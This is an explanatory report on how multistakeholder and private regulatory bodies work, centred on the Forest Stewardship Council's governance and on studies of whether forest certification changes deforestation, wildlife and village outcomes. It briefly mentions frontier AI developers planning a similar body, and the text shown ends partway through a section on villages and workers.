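# What multistakeholder forums have achieved in technology governance and what that implies for AI

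## What are multistakeholder and private regulatory bodies, and what would count as success?

A multistakeholder body is an organisation in which companies and at least one other group, such as campaigners, users, experts or governments, share formal decision-making. It is one form of private regulation, in which a non-state body writes, checks or enforces rules for companies. Well-known examples are the Forest Stewardship Council, which runs a certification scheme for timber; the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming system; and the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and human rights groups work on government demands for censorship and user data. In autumn 2026, several frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) planned to found a similar body.

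People have argued for decades about whether such bodies work. A fair amount of the argument comes from comparing organisations that share little beyond the label. Some only host conferences, while others can put a company out of business.

### From conference to regulator

*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) places about fifty schemes on a triangle according to who governs them, with states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs, broadly defined to include unions and ethical investors) at the corners. The firms' corner represents hundreds if not thousands of company and industry codes. Firms and NGOs jointly run fewer schemes, and only five on the triangle give all three groups a share of control. Before 1985, states did almost all of this kind of regulation. NGO and company codes spread from the mid-1980s, and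 most joint schemes came later.

The triangle does not show what a company loses by ignoring the rules, however. That depends on leverage, meaning whatever makes disobeying or leaving a body costly. Sorted that way, the family looks roughly like this:

| Kind of body | Example | What a company can lose by disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | Internet Governance Forum | Nothing, since there is no decision to disobey |
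| Industry club | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme of 1987 | Standing among its peers, at most its membership |
| Multistakeholder standard-setter | Forest Stewardship Council | A label, and the customers who insist on it |
| Body with contractual power | ICANN | A contract it needs to do business |
| Self-regulatory organisation under government supervision | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US brokers | Money in fines, or the right to work in the industry |

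The order is only approximate. A label can constrain companies more than a contract if all the big retailers insist on it, and Abbott and Snidal point out that pressure from customers, campaigners and trade associations often makes nominally voluntary rules mandatory in practice. The last row, however, differs in kind. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to make and enforce rules for its own members. Here it also has a government backstop, meaning a public authority that can approve, overrule or replace it, or punish those who defy it.

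At the other end is the Internet Governance Forum, which is among the best-known bodies described as "multistakeholder" but does not meet the definition above. Governments created it at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, whose closing text, the Tunis Agenda of 2005, gave the forum no oversight function and made its process non-binding. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) made the forum permanent, but it remains a platform for discussion. Verhulst (2016), in *The Practice and Craft of Multistakeholder Governance*, judged that the forum's working coalitions had little impact on the final shape of policies. A regulator with so little impact would be failing, but the forum's mandate is to discuss issues and exchange information, so this result is close to what its founders intended.

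### Four jobs

A body may set rules, check compliance, settle disputes and punish, and many do only some of these.

Comparing violation counts can misjudge both a body that only writes rules and one that also enforces them. Suppose two bodies forbid child labour in clothing factories. One only publishes a code, while the other also sends inspectors, hears complaints and expels offenders. Then someone finds a twelve-year-old working in a factory that had accepted both codes. This is weak evidence about the first body, which is better judged by whether its rule was clear and whether any brand, buyer or parliament adopted it. It is a failure for the second body, unless its own inspectors found the child, in which case it is some evidence that the checks work.

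Writing a rule is nearly enough when companies that ignore it mostly hurt themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), made up of volunteer engineers who write many of the internet's technical standards, can do without inspectors because a company that ignores those standards ends up with equipment that doesn't connect properly with anyone else's. Abbott and Snidal call this a coordination problem, in which each new participant gives the others more reason to join. Pollution and child labour are prisoner's dilemmas, in which everyone would be better off if all firms complied but each firm saves money by breaking the rule, whatever the rest do. So the success of internet standards is poor evidence that firms will follow costly rules without enforcement. A rule requiring a frontier developer to hold back a profitable model until testers have finished with it looks much more like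 a pollution rule than a technical standard.

### Why such bodies arise

States have often tried to regulate and failed to agree. Abbott and Snidal describe how campaigners demanded international rules after sweatshop scandals, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, while business mostly resisted mandatory ones. Companies opposed even the draft human rights norms that a UN sub-commission approved in 2003. National law has limited reach, given some 77,000 transnational firms with about 770,000 subsidiaries. Trade law also encouraged private regulation, since many observers read the World Trade Organization's rules as limiting what governments may demand about how foreign goods are made, and private labels face fewer such limits.

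Governments may also lack the expertise that companies and specialist groups have, or may prefer not to legislate. Internet naming is the standard example of that preference. In a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), the internet scholar Milton Mueller traces ICANN to a 1997 Clinton administration framework that rejected top-down government regulation in favour of private contracts.

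Some companies take part to protect their reputations or save money. Others have written largely symbolic codes to head off legislation, and critics have exposed a number of these as shams.

The right comparison for a body depends on why it exists. If no government was going to act, the alternative was no rules at all, and even a weak scheme may be an improvement. But a scheme that stopped a law that was on its way should be compared with that law, and it can leave people worse off even if it does some good.

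### A word from a summit

The word "multistakeholder" is newer than several of the bodies it now describes. Kummer (2013), in *Multistakeholder Cooperation*, traced its use from memory and a personal archive. Neither the UN resolution that convened the World Summit nor the summit's Geneva Declaration of 2003 contains the word. It does appear in the accompanying action plan, in a passage about web portals for indigenous peoples. It then appears 11 times in the report of a UN working group on internet governance and 18 times in the Tunis Agenda. Kummer recalls that the usual phrase for the existing arrangements during the summit's first phase was "private sector-leadership".

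Mueller goes further and argues that the label "multistakeholder" never described a governance model. He says nobody used the word while founding ICANN, the IETF or the regional registries that hand out internet addresses. The founders often spoke of "privatization", and IETF participants represented only themselves. In his account, the internet community adopted "multistakeholder" between 2002 and 2005, when governments at the summit were challenging ICANN's authority, because it softened the fact that the new institutions were taking power away from states.

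Alexander Klimburg disputes this history in *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*, published on CircleID. He finds stakeholder thinking already in the US government's 1998 policy papers on domain names, and notes that White House adviser Ira Magaziner wrote a role for ordinary users into ICANN's original bylaws.

Mueller seems to be right about the word itself, and Kummer, who favours the approach, gives much the same dates. On the substance, Klimburg has a point about ICANN but a weaker one about the IETF. The dispute matters because people cite the internet as proof that the model works. ICANN's *The Multistakeholder Model* (2024), for instance, partly credits the internet's success to policymaking in which companies, civil society, governments and technical experts "have equal say". If Mueller is even partly right, some of that success is due to self-selected engineers and private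 contracts, and that part tells us little about what happens when every affected group is represented. Mueller tests any such body by asking who makes its decisions and how.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a body's right to make rules. Doria, in *Use [and Abuse] of Multistakeholderism in the Internet*, observed that people have used, and perhaps abused, the term "multistakeholderism" to explain why one organisation has more legitimacy than another. Calling an organisation multistakeholder does not establish that it is more legitimate, and political scientists have more useful distinctions for assessing legitimacy.

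The German scholar Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy that comes from participation ("input", or government by the people) from legitimacy that comes from solving problems ("output", or government for the people). Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", which concerns the process between the two. It covers whether decision-makers are accountable, whether outsiders can see how they reached their decisions, whether the process is efficient and whether organised groups can get a hearing. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without another, for example if it includes every affected group but makes its decisions in private, or if it follows good procedures for years without solving any problems.

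Both scholars were writing about the European Union, which has voters, unlike a private body. Somebody must therefore first choose which groups count as affected by a private body's decisions, and others can challenge that choice. The voting rule also matters. Scharpf notes that participation can mean seeking the widest possible agreement or following a majority. If a body includes the companies it regulates, a strict consensus rule gives those companies a veto.

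It is unclear how far the different sources of legitimacy support one another. Schmidt thinks they can reinforce each other. Verhulst compared seven internet bodies and found that legitimacy and effectiveness are sometimes in tension. Different audiences also want different things, and Abbott and Snidal warn that a body that gains acceptance among businesses may lose it among campaigners, or vice versa.

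### Capture

A regulatory body is captured when its decisions are steered towards the interests of those it is meant to regulate, at others' expense. People allege capture much more often than they demonstrate it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weakness of the evidence an open secret among scholars of the subject. They also stress that capture varies in degree and kind, so a finding about one rule does not necessarily apply to another.

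Regulatory capture is hard to establish partly because it is hard to define. An article in Democracy Journal quotes the scholar Philip Wallach's point that "regulated firms getting their way" is not enough. The regulator must have abandoned the public interest at the industry's behest, and to show that, one has to say what the public interest was. The legal scholar Lawrence Baxter defines capture as heavily disproportionate influence by one group, to the improper disadvantage or exclusion of others whom the rules should also serve. His definition is easier to apply to multistakeholder bodies, because companies are supposed to have some influence in them and the dispute is over how much.

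Company funding and company representatives on the board therefore show only that there was an opportunity for capture. A convincing case for capture would identify a decision that fell short, in the companies' favour, of a benchmark set before the decision was made (the body's founding purpose is usually enough). It would then trace the shortfall to company pressure, for example by showing that successive drafts of a rule weakened after a large member threatened to leave. It would also have to address the possibility that the companies simply had the better argument, partly by checking whether experts with nothing at stake had reached the same view.

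Counting how many votes each side won can be very misleading. If campaigners win nine votes that would cost the industry little and lose the one that would cost it a lot of money, the industry may still control the body.

### Effectiveness and selection effects

Effectiveness is the difference a body makes to behaviour or harm, compared with what would have happened without it. Adopted rules are the easiest measure to count and the least informative. Suppose a clothing scheme forbids locked fire exits. Factories may sign up but unlock the doors only on inspection days, so their conduct hardly changes. Or they may keep the doors unlocked while buyers shift orders to cheaper factories outside the scheme. Conduct among members then improves, but just as many workers may die in fires. Harm matters most in the end, but where disasters are rare and very large, a few years without one prove little,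 and evaluators have to rely on conduct instead.

Even good data on conduct can deceive, because companies choose whether to join. A selection effect is the error of crediting a scheme with good conduct that its members would have shown anyway. Take an invented industry of 100 firms. Fifty are careful and commit 2 violations a year each; fifty are careless and commit 10 each. That makes 600 violations a year. Now someone launches a certificate:

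| Who joins | True effect on members | Violations per certified firm | Violations per uncertified firm | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 careful firms | None | 2 | 10 | 600 |
| All 50 careful firms | A quarter fewer | 1.5 | 10 | 575 |
| 10 careless firms | A quarter fewer | 7.5 | 5.6 | 575 |

In the first row, certified firms have 80% fewer violations than the others, even though certification has had no effect. In the second, certification cuts violations by 25% among members and about 4% across the industry, but comparing certified with uncertified firms suggests a cut of 85%. In the third, certified firms look worse than uncertified ones, although the scheme prevents exactly as many violations with ten members as it did with fifty. Voluntary schemes tend to attract firms that can comply cheaply, and these firms usually have the least to improve.

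Better studies compare each firm with its own record before it joined, and with similar firms that stayed out over the same period. Both comparisons can understate the scheme's effect. Firms may improve their conduct to qualify, so a baseline from the month before certification already includes part of the effect. Other firms may copy the scheme's rules without joining, which shrinks the measured gap between members and non-members.

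## How does the Forest Stewardship Council bind timber companies?

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has no legal power over anyone. It owns a trademark, a tick that turns into a tree, and influences companies by controlling who may print it on wood and paper and threatening to take it away. *FSC General Assembly 2025* (Robinson, 2025), whose author runs a firm that issues FSC certificates, reports that they covered over 160 million hectares of forest in November 2025. Robinson puts this at no more than 10% of productive forest, but it is about 14% of the 1.15 billion hectares he cites.

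### An alternative to boycotts

FSC's *Our History* begins with the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where governments failed to agree on a treaty to stop deforestation and adopted only non-binding principles, but planning for FSC had already started. *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005) describes a meeting in San Francisco in April 1991, where participants agreed to draft global forestry principles, and another in Washington in March 1992, three months before Rio, where participants elected an interim board. Synnott became FSC's first executive director after these meetings.

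A 1989 study for the International Tropical Timber Organization found only about 200,000 hectares of tropical rainforest under sustained-yield management across the member countries it examined. After that, suppliers could hardly vouch for tropical timber, and some campaigners were already promoting boycotts. The conservation group WWF thought a general boycott was too blunt because it gave loggers no clear reason to improve. Traders who wanted to keep selling tropical wood needed a way to show that it came from well-run forests.

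FSC's first substantial funding came from Austria. In 1992 the Austrian parliament required labels on imported tropical timber and raised the tariff on it by 70%. Austria backed down after Indonesia and Malaysia protested under world trade rules, but it kept the budget for the scheme, and WWF persuaded the government to spend part of it on setting up FSC.

The founding assembly met in Toronto in October 1993, with 134 people invited. Many of the campaigners immediately objected to sharing decisions with anyone who made money from timber, including B&Q, a British chain of home-improvement stores. Fewer objected as the meeting went on, partly because indigenous delegates from Brazil and Papua New Guinea turned out not to oppose all logging in tropical forests. A small group abstained to the end.

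The interim board had wanted a foundation without voting members because it feared that an interest group could take over a membership organisation. It gave way when it saw that the participants would not accept a body in which they had no future say. To prevent a takeover, the assembly divided the members into chambers with fixed voting weights, at first 25% for companies and 75% for social and environmental groups together. FSC's first general assembly nearly collapsed in 1996, and consultants who watched it while designing the Marine Stewardship Council, a similar scheme for fish, recommended that the new body have no members.

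### How a motion passes

FSC now has an economic, a social and an environmental chamber, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries ("North") and poorer countries ("South") each have half the voting weight, and within each half, organisations have 90% and individuals 10%. The economic chamber's share stays at a third however many companies join.

Under the rules that FSC (2025) set for its latest assembly, a motion has to clear several hurdles. Members holding more than half of each chamber's voting power must vote, and abstentions count towards this quorum but not towards the result. The motion then needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the vote overall. The board cannot modify a motion that has passed. Some invented votes show how this works:

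| Motion | Environmental | Social | Economic | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a pesticide | 95% | 90% | 45% | 77% | Fails, no majority in the economic chamber |
| Allow more pesticides | 20% | 45% | 100% | 55% | Fails, in two chambers and overall |
| Phase the pesticide out over ten years | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails, below two-thirds overall |
| Phase it out over five, with exemptions | 75% | 70% | 60% | 68% | Passes |

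The split between North and South can also defeat a motion. Suppose the economic chamber has 40 northern and 10 southern companies. If 30 northern companies (75%) and 2 southern ones (20%) vote yes, the chamber's support is the average of the two percentages, 47.5%. The motion fails although 32 of the 50 companies voted for it.

No one can pass a change alone, but blocking one is fairly easy because it takes only half of one chamber, which is a sixth of the total vote.

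The economic chamber has blocked motions that most of the total vote supported. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, an analysis by a campaign group, describes two examples from the 2022 assembly in Bali. A motion on mandatory tracing of wood won 74% of the total vote, including 90% in the environmental chamber, but failed because 54% of the economic chamber opposed it. Another motion, which would have required any firm advertising an FSC trading certificate to handle some FSC wood, won 69% overall but failed because 74% of the economic chamber voted against it.

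Earthsight says the timber industry organises to veto the most important reforms. The charge has some force on tracing, since the label exists so that buyers know where wood comes from. But the veto protects campaigners too. At the same assembly, 73% of the economic chamber backed a proposal that would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it, and the social and environmental groups voted it down. Earthsight also counts a motion on FSC's head-office culture among the industry's vetoes, but that motion won only 52% overall and would have failed the two-thirds test anyway. A veto generally helps whoever prefers the existing rule, so companies gain from it where the rules are loose and campaigners gain where they are strict.

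Members considered tracing again at the 2025 assembly in Panama, this time on a motion from Kingfisher, which owns B&Q, and passed it. The motion asks for an assessment and then a roadmap, with a target date of 2030, so it does not yet require anyone to report anything. Members passed 16 of the 42 motions submitted. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists proposals for a fourth, Indigenous chamber and for tighter oversight of auditors, both of which failed.

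### From forest to shop

Owners of FSC-certified forests must meet global principles covering areas including indigenous peoples' and workers' rights, environmental impact and management planning. National standards translate these principles into requirements for local forests. Sweden's was the first that FSC endorsed, in the mid-1990s. The forest owner chooses and pays an auditor, called a certifier, to inspect the forest. FSC's control is indirect, because it accredits the certifiers rather than inspecting forests itself. It signed contracts with the first four certifiers in February 1996, and a separate company has run the accreditation programme since 2005.

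The log then goes to a sawmill, a furniture factory and perhaps a wholesaler. Each needs a chain-of-custody certificate, which requires an auditor to check how the business separates certified wood from other wood or tracks its quantity. Businesses held more than 60,000 of these certificates in 2024. If one firm in the chain lacks a certificate, nobody further along can sell the wood as certified. A table made partly with wood from uncertified forests may carry the "FSC Mix" label if the manufacturer has checked that wood for serious problems such as illegal logging.

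A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate over a serious breach, but finding the breach is harder. A sawmill could buy 100 cubic metres of certified timber and sell 150 as certified. Each customer would see a valid certificate and a plausible invoice, and the mill's auditor would see whatever books the mill chose to show. To find the extra 50, someone would have to compare the mill's sales with its customers' purchases. Kingfisher's proposed system would do roughly this by having sellers report the volume and species of every sale and buyers confirm them.

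FSC's most severe sanction is to "disassociate" from a corporate group, which shuts all of the group's companies out of certification. FSC can do this when a group breaks its Policy for Association. According to FSC (2024), the policy lists six unacceptable activities that a company and its whole corporate group must avoid, in uncertified forests as well as certified ones. They include illegal logging, human rights violations and turning natural forest into plantations. Without such a policy, a company could point to one well-managed forest while a subsidiary cleared another.

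### Why companies signed up

Synnott recalls that in August 1991 he met the owner of a Bolivian logging company who was cutting the most accessible mahogany as fast as he could and was bitterly hostile to certification. Any serious standard would have ended his business. Companies like his were not going to volunteer for certification, and European shoppers had never heard of them.

Timber suppliers could ignore protesters far more easily than they could ignore a retailer like Home Depot. In the late 1980s, journalists and environmental groups began to target retailers over the wood they bought, and B&Q launched a timber-buying policy in the same month as Synnott's conversation in Bolivia. In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network led protests against Home Depot, the largest home-improvement chain. In 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the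 end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood.

The political scientists Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom studied this mechanism in *Governing Through Markets* (2004), comparing British Columbia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden. Campaigners had the most leverage over large companies that sold to buyers abroad, and much less over small woodland owners, who had no brand to protect and were often represented by strong associations.

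FSC certificates covered 10 million hectares by 1999, 100 million by 2008 and more than 200 million in 2021. The total has since fallen, largely because FSC suspended its trade certificates in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Rival labels

Industry responded with its own labels. The American Forest & Paper Association founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. In 1999, European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC approves national schemes, including SFI, and has become the world's largest forest certification system. If a retailer accepts any of these labels, its suppliers can choose the cheapest, and FSC loses leverage.

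There is decent evidence that FSC led its rivals to improve, at least in procedure. SFI started as a trade association's code for its own members. It later added outside audits, a board with seats for environmental groups and a product label, which made it look more like FSC. Cashore and colleagues interpret moves like these as attempts to win acceptance from the buyers FSC was trying to attract.

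It is less clear that the rivals' forests improved as much as their procedures. Speare-Cole (2026) reported in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* that PEFC agreed to revise its claims on its British website after Friends of the Earth complained to the UK's advertising regulator. The campaigners' research had linked timber from a PEFC-endorsed Malaysian scheme to deforestation and violations of indigenous rights.

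The argument that competition diluted FSC's own standards rests on changes that made it easier to join or stay, including the mixed label and a 2025 motion on logging in primary forests. The motion replaced fixed thresholds for protecting large intact forests with a test based on conservation outcomes. Its sponsor, the biologist Joeri Zwerts, says in Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* that the issue had stalled FSC's growth for ten years, and that FSC would soon have lost all relevance in the Amazon without the motion. His account suggests that the fear of losing territory influences FSC's rules, but it does not show that the new rule is weaker. Zwerts negotiated the text with Indigenous peoples, among others, before all three chambers approved it.

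On balance, the evidence that standards rose looks stronger than the evidence that they were diluted. Either change is hard to attribute to competition between the schemes, though, because campaigners were pressing all of them at the same time.

### Charges of weak control

Greenpeace took part in the 1991 meeting in San Francisco and spent years trying to reform FSC from inside. At the 2011 assembly it proposed giving outsiders access to full audit reports, except for confidential material. As a concession, the motion would also have freed companies from paying for translations, according to Preferred by Nature, which reported that it narrowly failed after industry representatives raised concerns about confidentiality. Greenpeace International left FSC in 2018. Its 2021 report *Destruction: Certified* argued that certification schemes, including FSC, had not stopped forest destruction and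 had helped companies look greener than they were.

Earthsight published two investigations linking IKEA, a founding member of FSC, to illegally logged wood from Ukraine and Russia that carried FSC certification. In 2021 it organised an open letter in which it and 33 other groups called for systemic reform of FSC. It also objects that loggers pay their own certifiers, which FSC has discussed changing but has not changed.

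FSC disputes how common fraud is. When Preferred by Nature, itself a certifier, wrote in 2025 that false claims were widespread, FSC replied that the references were outdated and lacked verified evidence. According to Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe*, it pointed to a new tracing tool and to a programme of checks in Eurasia that had led it to block several certificate holders. The blocked firms are evidence that FSC acts on some cases, but they give little indication of how many it misses. Neither side can settle that number without the matched sales records that the economic chamber voted against in 2022.

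### Asia Pulp and Paper and APRIL

FSC has disassociated from two of the world's largest paper producers, both of which operate in Indonesia. It cut ties with Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) in 2007 for converting natural forest to plantations on a large scale, and with Asia Pacific Resources International (APRIL) in 2013.

For years, companies that had replaced natural forest with plantations after 1994 had no realistic way to return to FSC, because it did not certify those plantations. In 2022 the members moved that date to the end of 2020 and approved a "remedy framework" for companies that had caused past damage. A company must work with the people it harmed, have outsiders assess the damage, and restore what was lost or compensate for it. It becomes eligible for certification only after a third party verifies the result. Supporters argued that a company with no hope of returning had no reason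 to compensate anyone. The Rainforest Action Network, which says APP and APRIL together cleared more than 2 million hectares of rainforest, called the change a "massive risk" to FSC's reputation. The change passed easily in all three chambers, with 90% support in the environmental one, so it is hard to call it an industry takeover.

APP signed a remedy agreement in May 2024. Six months later FSC learned that Jackson Wijaya, who owns the North American paper company Domtar, was also becoming the owner of APP. Domtar has more than 7 million hectares under FSC certificates, over 4% of all FSC-certified area worldwide. If the two companies count as one corporate group, FSC has grounds under its policy to expel Domtar too.

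FSC suspended APP's process in January 2025 and began a legal review. It also shelved an independent inquiry into whether the companies had been linked all along. FSC's *APP Domtar FAQs* (2025) explains that they would now share an owner anyway. In mid-2025, FSC lifted the suspension before the review was complete. Its *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy* explains that people at a forum in Jakarta had asked for faster results. The Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights group quoted in Mongabay's *Pulp and paper giant APP moves closer to regaining FSC stamp* (2025), doubted that FSC had enough information to proceed. FSC has an obvious reason to interpret its group rule narrowly here, although nobody has shown that this drove the decision.

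Delay also harms the victims. According to Preferred by Nature, 5,000 people in Sumatra and Kalimantan were still waiting for remedy. A motion at the 2025 assembly would have tightened oversight of the remedy process, but it failed. Soeprihanto (2025) had argued in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* that new requirements would hinder what already worked.

APRIL began its remedy process in November 2023. FSC suspended the process in September 2025 over reports that people from a company in APRIL's group had attacked members of an Indigenous community in North Sumatra. APRIL commissioned an independent investigation and drew up a plan in response, and on 3 June 2026 FSC found that APRIL had met the conditions for resuming.

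The process stayed suspended anyway. On 28 May APRIL had announced that it would relax its own cut-off date for deforestation by suppliers from 2015 to the end of 2020. FSC also understood that APRIL planned to buy from companies reported to have cleared forest even after 2020. Environmental groups urged FSC to end the process altogether (Jong 2026, *Pulp and paper giant APRIL's supplier choices put FSC remedy process to the test*).

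Both companies negotiated to regain the label, so losing it evidently hurt them to some degree. But both had stayed in business without it for more than a decade, and in 2026 APRIL put its wood supply ahead of getting it back. The Indonesian government had a stronger sanction. On 19 November 2026 it revoked an APRIL subsidiary's permit for 338,536 hectares in Sumatra, citing peatland fires, unauthorised land use and damage to protected areas, according to MET Magazine's *Indonesia Revokes Forestry Licence for APRIL Group's RAPP in Riau*.

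## Has forest certification changed what happens in forests?

Between 2000 and 2013, FSC-certified logging concessions in Cameroon lost 0.21% of their forest, while uncertified ones lost 0.44%. *Impacts of certification, uncertified concessions, and protected areas on forest loss* (Panlasigui, Rico-Straffon and colleagues, 2018) calculated both figures from satellite images, but explains that such raw comparisons are misleading, so the gap doesn't show that certification halves deforestation. Cameroon's national parks, for example, lost only 0.09% of their forest over the same years, against 2.3% in forests outside parks and concessions. But the parks are on average 15 kilometres from a road, and the other forests about 3. When the paper compared the parks with similar forest elsewhere, it found that they had no detectable effect overall.

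Location can distort the figures for certified forests in the same way, and self-selection is a further problem because the forests' managers chose to apply. Romero, Sills and colleagues argued in 2017 that FSC certification in the tropics was due for an evaluation stringent enough to rule out other explanations for any improvement. Only a handful of studies come close to that standard.

### Building a comparison group

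Researchers cannot observe what a certified forest would have looked like without certification, so they have to estimate it, mostly by combining two techniques.

The first method is matching, in which researchers pair each certified forest with an uncertified one that was similar before certification in slope, distance to roads, local population and other factors that might affect clearing. Matching can't account for differences that nobody measured, such as how conscientious the manager is.

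Difference-in-differences helps with those because it compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a certified forest goes from losing 3% of its trees a year to losing 2%, while its uncertified match goes from 3% to 2.5%. The estimated effect of certification is half a point, because the uncertified forest also improved by half a point. A manager's conscientiousness cancels out if it was the same before and after certification, because it affects both measurements. The method assumes that the two forests would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before certification, as Panlasigui and colleagues did in Cameroon, but not whether they would have matched afterwards.

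An Indonesian study shows how this works with real numbers. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, examined four concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, which gained FSC certificates between 2005 and 2007. They found 67 villages whose land overlapped these concessions. For each, they picked the most similar village from a pool of 832 in uncertified logging concessions. One village could serve as the match for several others, and 33 ended up in the comparison group. They then took satellite readings of forest cover for 2000, 2006 and 2008 and gave every village a score:

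(points of forest cover lost from 2000 to 2006) − (points lost from 2006 to 2008)

A high score means forest loss slowed or reversed. The certified villages averaged 19.99 and their matches 15.02. The difference, 4.97, is the basis for the paper's headline finding that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points.

That finding is only weak evidence that certification slowed forest loss in Kalimantan. The standard error is 2.90, so the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 11 points. The 67 villages belong to only four concessions, so one good manager could account for a large share of the result. The formula also compares a six-year period with a later two-year period. A village that steadily lost 3 points a year would score 12 (18 minus 6), and one that steadily lost 1 point a year would score 4, although the rate of loss had not changed in either.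 The formula therefore gives higher scores to villages that were already losing forest faster, and the researchers did not match villages on past rates of loss.

### Chile, Mexico and Cameroon

The best evidence that certification can reduce deforestation comes from Chile, where timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) studied land owned by forestry companies, where the companies converted 38% of the natural forest to plantations between 1986 and 2011. Three private schemes were meant to stop this. Two were certification standards, FSC and CERTFOR. The industry's trade association developed CERTFOR with government agencies, and PEFC later endorsed it. The third, the Joint Solutions Project, was a 2003 agreement in which two large companies promised campaigners and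 Home Depot to stop clearing natural forest on their land.

The researchers compared how each property's conversion rate changed between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011 with the change on matched properties outside all three schemes. FSC certification on its own cut conversion by 0.87 percentage points a year, give or take 0.37, which is a large effect given that the average across all the properties was 2.35% a year in the first period. The result held in both of the alternative statistical models they tried. CERTFOR on its own had no clear effect, so although FSC's rivals may have copied its procedures, the industry's version did less to protect forests, at least in Chile.

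The three schemes together reduced conversion by between 2% and 23%, but even that range is a bit optimistic. Properties with the same owner tend to behave alike, and once the researchers allowed for this, the pooled effect was no longer statistically significant. All three schemes also prohibited conversion, yet a 23% cut would still leave a great deal of clearing. Some of that clearing probably happened before the ban applied, because the second period began several years before the schemes took effect.

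*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation in Mexico. The 2015 working paper behind it, which has the same title, compares 64 certified forests, nearly all community-owned, with matched forests from a pool of 2,946 over the period 2001 to 2012. It tests for effects before certification, in each year after it, in the north and south separately, and among selectively logged forests. None of the estimates was statistically significant, and most were in the direction of slightly more clearing.

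The Cameroonian result was also null. Panlasigui and colleagues compared 20 certified concessions with 94 uncertified ones and estimated that certification reduced forest loss by 0.02 percentage points a year, which they could not distinguish from zero. They found a significant reduction only in the East, where most of the certified land lay, of 0.03 points a year.

These results don't show that certification works in Chile but fails in Mexico and Cameroon. In the matched Mexican sample, the estimated effect was 0.03 percentage points of extra clearing a year, with a standard error of about the same size, against average clearing of 0.11% a year. That rules out a cut of much more than a quarter, but it is consistent with a smaller one, including most of the 2–23% range from Chile.

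The estimate for Cameroon is even harder to interpret. Uncertified concessions lost only about 0.03% of their forest a year, so a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, if real, would be more than half of the usual loss. The paper claims to convincingly rule out large effects. This seems right in terms of hectares, since 0.02% of the certified area is about 300 hectares a year, but certification could still have prevented a large share of the small amount of forest loss.

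Results from other countries are similar. *Do forest concessions decrease deforestation* summarises work by Rana and Sills on Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia. They found less deforestation in most of the certified concessions they examined, but the difference was rarely large enough to rule out chance.

### What forest cover misses

Only a small part of the FSC standard concerns the number of trees left standing. Loggers in Cameroon took less than one tree per hectare in 2006, according to fieldwork cited by Panlasigui and colleagues, and satellite images with 30-metre pixels usually miss logging this light. They also miss poached elephants and bulldozed stream banks. Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues (2025), who call the existing estimates "sparse and unsurprisingly mixed", have therefore added newer data on forest degradation to their analysis of the Peruvian Amazon.

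Camera traps can record some of what satellites can't. Joeri Zwerts, the biologist who later sponsored FSC's motion on logging in primary forests, led a 2024 study in Nature. His team analysed 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species from 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them FSC-certified. The cameras recorded mammals more often in the certified concessions. The gap was widest for animals above 10 kilograms and for threatened species such as forest elephants and gorillas.

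Certification could plausibly protect wildlife, because logging roads let hunters into the forest and FSC requires companies to keep intruders out. But the cameras recorded conditions only after certification, so the photographs would look much the same if the certified companies had started with more wildlife or better guards. The photographs are good evidence that certified concessions hold more large mammals, and somewhat weaker evidence that certification is the reason.

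In Kalimantan, certified villages gained about 4 square kilometres more "perforated" forest (forest along the edges of interior gaps) than matched uncertified villages. Miteva and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective logging, which can be better than clear-cutting but still disturbs species that need a closed canopy.

Sweden has unusually good data on this kind of damage. The government's Forest Agency inspects a random sample of sites before and after felling to measure how much sensitive habitat, waterside buffer and unusual old growth survived. Economists phoned small private owners to ask whether they held FSC or PEFC certificates, and combined the answers with the inspection records. Certified owners did no better than uncertified owners at protecting these areas, leaving trees and high stumps standing, or setting land aside for conservation. They had plenty of room to improve,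 since felling had damaged some of the protected area on about two-thirds of the inspected plots.

The Swedish result does not cover large timber companies. All of them already held FSC certificates, so the economists had no uncertified ones to compare them with.

### Villages and workers

The Kalimantan study also has the most detailed evidence on local people. Compared with the villages they were matched to, certified villages became less likely to report air pollution (by 31 percentage points), to report any acute respiratory infection (32 points) and to rely on firewood as their main fuel (33 points). They also had fewer malnourished residents, 0.3 per village compared with 0.9.

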